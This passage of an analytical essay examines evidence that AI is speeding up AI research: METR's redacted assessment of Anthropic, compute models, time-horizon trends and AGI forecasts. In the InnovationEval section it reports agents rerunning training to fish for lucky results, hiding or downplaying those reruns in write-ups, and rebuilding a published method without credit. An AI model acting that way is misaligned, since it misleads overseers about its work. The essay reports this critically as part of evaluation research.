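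Including the newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that the benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Either way, the estimate varies too much with the choice of models to establish whether progress has doubled.

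The main difficulty is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because rivals would benefit from knowing which methods worked. But the redactions cover the estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to take METR's word on the two subjects that matter most here.

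There are some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company during or before the period in question, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also said that it might lose access in future for criticising redactions. Its estimate is a judgment by informed outsiders, which is stronger evidence than a company's claim about itself but weaker than published data.

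### A threshold at two

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of that document, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

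The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little when the possible error is so large. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already reached that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

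### What caused the acceleration

The rate of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI systems that do research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem before answering, and a related Epoch AI analysis found that they improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A single new method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured.

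METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that earlier change, and the new acceleration is in addition to it. Another new method could have appeared in late 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration when it began, and that AI has since become the main cause. Its reasons are redacted.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. But laboratories use compute for experiments as well as final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments once AI made its researchers faster. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

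Greenblatt's formula makes the effect easy to see. Suppose AI triples the amount of research labour, and the laboratory triples its experimental compute to keep up:

3^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 1.83 × 1.64 = 3

Research goes three times as fast with AI and the extra compute, but AI alone would have made it only 1.83 times as fast. Without AI, however, the laboratory might never have bought the extra compute, so one could also credit AI with the whole factor of three. Both answers are reasonable. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for deciding whether to limit compute, because it shows how much of the acceleration a limit could prevent.

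The share of the increase that AI caused also matters for Anthropic's threshold. The main estimate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate of 1. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it raised the rate to about 1.7. If it caused less than half, it raised the rate to less than 1.45.

Outsiders know that Anthropic's total compute has grown quickly, but not how the company divides it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending presumably pays for answering customers' requests. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

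### How fast would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra estimates in three steps that their speedup would have to be about tenfold.

Cotra begins with the fact that better methods are only one source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, and that chips and spending together multiply it by 3.75, for a total of 11.25. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 11.25-fold every six months, or about 127-fold in a year. If chips and spending still contributed only a factor of 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of about 34 instead of 3. They would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast, because 3^3.2 is about 34. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

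Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, so a two- to threefold gain takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, and a laboratory that moves twice as fast uses up the easy ones twice as fast. She thinks the necessary figure may be about ten after some months at the higher pace.

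Cotra describes this as every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many staff would achieve much less, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating. She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the gain from internal models at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her figure. But similar self-reports in March gave a gain of four times, when Kwa's arithmetic suggested it was closer to two or three.

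Her estimate shrinks quickly under different assumptions. If Anthropic also increased its experimental compute faster than before, as Tadepalli supposes, its researchers need not be nearly so fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same figures require algorithms to improve only about 1.9 times as fast, and squaring that reduces her estimate to 3.6. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving faster than they used to without a tenfold gain.

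### Rediscovering a published method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do a whole piece of research. The agent must invent a technique for the later stages of a model's training that beats a strong existing method. The evaluators compare its result with that of a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the first two models tested had not been trained on that paper.

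Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, or one AI chip running for about four months. Fable 5 found nothing that worked. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times and excluded gains Sol got merely by repeating runs, Sol's share of the human method's gain fell to 15%. That remaining gain seems to have come from methods Sol had copied.

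Both models also wrote up their work misleadingly. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best result, so chance made a useless method look good. In its working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check everything, the same bottleneck Anthropic has met in code review.

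Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The agents had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence that they could not replace an average one. The human method was chosen for comparison after it had succeeded, and many competent researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have found nothing. The evidence also comes from only one task.

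Agents did far better on a different problem in a small experiment Anthropic ran in April. The question was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. An agent can improve quickly when every attempt gets a reliable score, whereas the scores in InnovationEval were noisy enough to mislead people.

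InnovationEval is consistent with METR's assessment, because METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI may still save researchers most of their time even if it can't run a research programme itself.

### How much judgment research needs

Anthropic acknowledges that people still do most of the work of deciding which problems matter, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach. To measure whether Claude is catching up, the company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the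 suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April.

The researchers had gone wrong in all these cases, which made them much easier than usual for Claude to beat. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the bad ones and 20% on the good ones would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. We don't know how common they are, and a copy of Claude may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

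Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people assume, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a fair description of much of the field, and Genewein and colleagues also attribute most gains in algorithms to small improvements. It would explain how progress could speed up even though agents did badly on InnovationEval. But the speed-up could stop if small improvements run out and the next gain needs a new idea, as Altman and Hassabis both suspect it might.

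### Is compute the limit?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers need a lot of compute to find an algorithm that then greatly reduces the compute needed for training.

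How far a shortage of compute would hold AI research back depends on whether a better researcher can get more out of the same experiments. In the ten-week project, the two weeks of waiting never change. In Greenblatt's formula, labour can always make up for some lack of compute, for example by choosing more promising experiments, running them on smaller models or stopping the failures early. With compute held fixed, the two models give these overall speed-ups:

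| AI makes the researchers' own work faster by | Fixed waiting time (20% of the original project) | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 44.7 |

The two can't be told apart at ten times, so present experience gives almost no evidence about which is right. They differ completely on what happens if AI takes over the rest of the work. I would not trust either in the bottom row. Some experiments take a fixed time, because a problem that appears only in large models can't be studied in a small one. But nobody has ever had researchers who think a thousand times as fast, and they might find ways around much of the waiting.

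Money can also relieve the shortage. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about eightfold in 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps to make better models. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research, but it is slower, because building a data centre takes longer than starting another thousand agents.

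### Thirty months, or a slowdown

AI can make research faster every year without making progress faster, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find. Suppose a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its training methods in six months. Each doubling makes research 50% faster, but the next one needs more work. If it needs 20% more work, it takes 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 times as long, or 4.8 months, and progress speeds up. If it needs 80% more, it takes 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2 times as long, or 7.2 months, and progress slows down.

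If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the total approaches 30 months as the number of doublings grows, but never reaches it. The sum of the endless series is

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

The times needed for a given number of doublings, under the different assumptions, are:

| Doublings completed | Each takes 20% less time | Each takes the same time | Each takes 20% more time |
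|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 10.8 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 18 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 30 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 60 | 155.8 |

No laboratory could fit infinitely many doublings into 30 months. By the tenth, each would take less than a month, and the length of a training run would start to limit the pace. But ten doublings are already a roughly thousandfold gain, so a limit that appeared only then would come too late to prevent rapid change.

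The cases are hard to tell apart early on. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest are only 2.4 months apart, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. A rate of 1.9 times the old one therefore fits all three columns. It shows that progress has sped up once, but not whether it will keep speeding up.

More benchmark scores would help only slowly, and the benchmarks are becoming less useful. In August, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026), and METR makes the same complaint about the benchmarks in Anthropic's index. It would be quicker to measure how much faster research has become and how much harder improvements are to find, since these two quantities determine how long the next doubling takes.

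Evaluators could measure the speed of research by repeating InnovationEval with every new model, using several papers the model has never seen and the same amount of compute each time. If the agents' share of the human gain rose from 15% to 30% and then to 60%, each model would be a better researcher than the last. To measure the difficulty of improvements, a laboratory could record how many experiments and how much compute it needs for each gain of a given size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how they allocate compute, and how well they oversee their agents. These figures would be more useful if they separated experiments from final training runs, because Tadepalli's argument depends on that difference.

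Laboratories could also record how much of each project is spent waiting. In the ten-week project, waiting takes up 20% of the time at first and 71% once AI has made everything else ten times as fast. If waiting grows to take up most of the working week at Anthropic and OpenAI, the speedup is close to the ceiling in Amdahl's law. If its share stays near 20% while projects get shorter, researchers are finding ways to shorten the experiments too, and the ceiling is higher than the simple calculation implies.

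## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and their record

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, moved their dates earlier by about a year or more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose to do its research without any human researchers, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might still be unable to do other work, such as running a letting office, so this isn't a forecast of AGI under most definitions in use.

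### Forecasts of different events

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often have different events in mind. The main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest, are:

- **A "weakly general" system.** On the forecasting site Metaculus, this means one system that passes a kind of Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns an old video game. A harder Metaculus question also asks for a robot that can assemble a model car.
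- **An Automated Coder.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI that a leading AI company would rather keep for coding than keep its human software engineers.
- **A Superhuman AI Researcher**, as above.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** This is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.
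- **Automation of all work**, including physical work.

The same people can give forecasts decades apart depending on which event they are asked about. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The forecast for machines that could do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

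Recent forecasts give far earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the company's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would work under human supervision. A forecast that readers debated at Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. It gives a separate date for when AI will actually be doing half of those jobs, perhaps ten years later.

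The table also includes older forecasts, such as those from a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The tournament's "superforecasters" are people with an excellent record of forecasting on geopolitical questions.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Central date | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
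| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | | Under 50% in 2027 |
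| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All the abilities of the human mind | 2028 to 2029 | |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI that matches Nobel laureates | | About 50% within one to three years |
| Marcus | December 2026 | AGI | | Not in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2025 | 80% success on three-hour software tasks | End of 2026 | |
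| Metaculus | December 2024 | General AI, including robotics | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |

(The ranges for Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and those from the tournament are 90% intervals.)

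Some sceptics give no date. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They therefore care much less about when a laboratory reaches some milestone than about how fast people adopt the technology.

### Extending a trend

The best-known method of forecasting extends METR's measurements of time horizons. METR gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also done, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

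P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

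In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for a horizon of H hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

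Both waits would nearly double under METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, reported in *METR Time Horizons*. Requiring more reliability adds a further delay. In METR's original paper, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If the same ratio holds now, the best models have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, and reaching any target at 80% success takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching it at 50%.

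| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month, 50% success | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| A working month, 80% success | 18 months (May 2028) | 35 months (October 2029) |
| A working year, 50% success | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| A working year, 80% success | 31 months (June 2029) | 60 months (November 2031) |

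Few employers would accept an 80% success rate. The same curve implies that a model with these horizons succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The starting figure of 27 hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move every date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

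One bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Human times for long tasks are also scarce. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the task set in use early in the year included 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not necessarily raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the past growth came from crossing this easier stretch. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take,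 as the extrapolation assumes, but nobody knows whether that still holds for tasks that take a year.

*METR Time Horizons* also argues that the fast trend can't last. Laboratories sped up progress by spending much more on reinforcement learning, starting from a small base. Once that spending takes up a large part of their computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed as of November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

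### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of somebody's job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times are skilled but new to the problem. An employee who already knows the codebase would be quicker, so a "27-hour task" might take that person much less time.

For the letting firm, a METR-style task would be writing a program that reconciles rents against bank statements, given the files and a full specification. Keeping forty landlords content for a month takes about as many hours, but it has no specification, and the firm learns how well it went when the contracts come up for renewal.

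METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures on how its own agents do at real research work. The agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. They fail three-quarters of the time at complex programming for the software that runs trained models.

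Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He compares a horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with one of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, a ratio of 133. That ratio is probably too high, because METR measured about 27 hours two months later, and at only 50% success. The true benchmark figure at 80% is likely nearer 5 hours, which still leaves a ratio of 27. Naam also considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would keep any model below 80%.

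If both of OpenAI's figures are right, making a task fifteen times longer cuts the success rate only from 80% to about 46%. On METR's curve, the same change would cut it to 28%. In real work, length seems to matter less, as it did for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the kind of task seems to matter more. If so, a forecast based only on task length will be too early for some jobs and too late for others.

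### A model with feedback

A trend line also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which the AI Futures Model includes. The model simulates growth in computing power and research staff, and lets AI contribute more to research as it improves, first by writing code and later through "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

The simulation needs to know how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Originally the forecasters expressed this as a time horizon, but Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. In August 2026 they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

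months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an Automated Coder, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which is May 2028. Starting from 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, the same calculation gives 44 months and a date in 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by about two years depending on present uplift, which METR has had great difficulty measuring.

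The forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027, which the team considered the single most likely year but not the median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and others on the team had later medians.

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The team had moved its forecasts later mainly because it had come to think AI helps researchers less before it fully automates their coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say they lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

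In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% success, from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

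The November revision was the largest. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They tried several ways to update:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
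| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of these methods draw on data from the same company, and METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3. Discarding the simulations that don't match the 1.7 also assumes that the model is sound and that one of its unlikely outcomes occurred. When a model gives something a 4% chance and it happens, the model may well be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

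Ajeya Cotra reaches an even earlier date, writing that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, after testing the newest models, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

### How past forecasts turned out

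Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past eighteen months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says that progress the leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

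Most of the outcomes below come from Todd. The rows marked "survey" come from a forecasting survey that Epoch AI graded in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, though the figures for software repairs are the ones Lifland and Kokotajlo report.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
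| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% a year early |
| Cybench, a computer security test, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most of the expert panel) | 3 hours | Reached in April |
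| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most of the expert panel) | 4% | 5.7% |

Forecasts have missed by the most in mathematics, where software can often check the answer. They were much more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. This record is a good reason to expect AI to gain checkable skills sooner than forecast, but a weaker reason to expect AI that replaces most workers sooner.

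Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores on very hard tests. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the next comparable step is to 8%, not 6%, so models can solve most of a test soon after scoring close to zero on it.

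Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the forecast she had abandoned. The match is partly luck, because METR measured the November figure on a different and harder set of tasks. The 12-hour estimate also had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with almost any view of the trend.

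*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it contains so many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the team revised this to between 70% and 90%. The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from March 2027 to the spring of 2028.

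The results behind the average differed widely. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. The speed-up that AI gives to research, which matters most to the plot, was far behind. The forecasters' own early estimate put it at only 17% of what the scenario predicted, as a critic points out in a discussion at Second Thoughts that includes a reply from Kokotajlo's side. In November, the same forecasters calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must be real progress, but a measure that can go from far behind to well ahead in nine months is also very noisy.

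Older forecasts have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. A study for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the research literature.

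Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation a system as capable as a human brain would need, and when someone could afford it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's verdict that Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips but badly wrong on algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so an error like this can put a forecast decades out even if most of its other inputs are right.

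### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions of AGI, and more evidence about AI won't remove that part. Two people who agree that a system will automate AI research in 2028 and household plumbing in 2045 can still give dates for AGI that are 17 years apart.

The trend is less uncertain than it used to be. Before its November update, METR's own fit gave a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, those limits imply a horizon of one working year in 21 to 32 months. It is still unclear whether METR's tasks resemble the work that people have in mind.

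The possibility that a capability is missing, such as the lasting memory that Hassabis worries about, stretches the late end of a forecast much more than it moves the median. Suppose there is a 70% chance that present methods are enough and AGI arrives between one and five years from now, with every date equally likely. In the other 30% of cases, AGI requires a new idea as large as the transformer, and the chance of finding one within t years is t / (t + 9), by Alexander's version of Lindy's Law. Including those cases moves the median from 3 years to 3.4, but it moves the date by which AGI is 90% likely from 4.6 years to 18. This is probably part of why Lifland's range for an Automated Coder ran to 2070 while his median was 2030. Someone can therefore take the sceptics quite seriously and still have an early median.

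The feedback loop mostly affects how close together the milestones are. If AI greatly speeds up research, AI that can do all white-collar work might follow a Superhuman AI Researcher within months. The AI Futures Project's odds for 2027 suggest it expects something like this. If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, the gap could be many years. Dwarkesh Patel, who has long doubted that models can learn on the job as people do, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

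Finally, governments or companies could deliberately slow development. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that they won't. For example, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. Lifland and colleagues want a pause and hope that their forecast will help to bring one about, in which case their dates will be too early.
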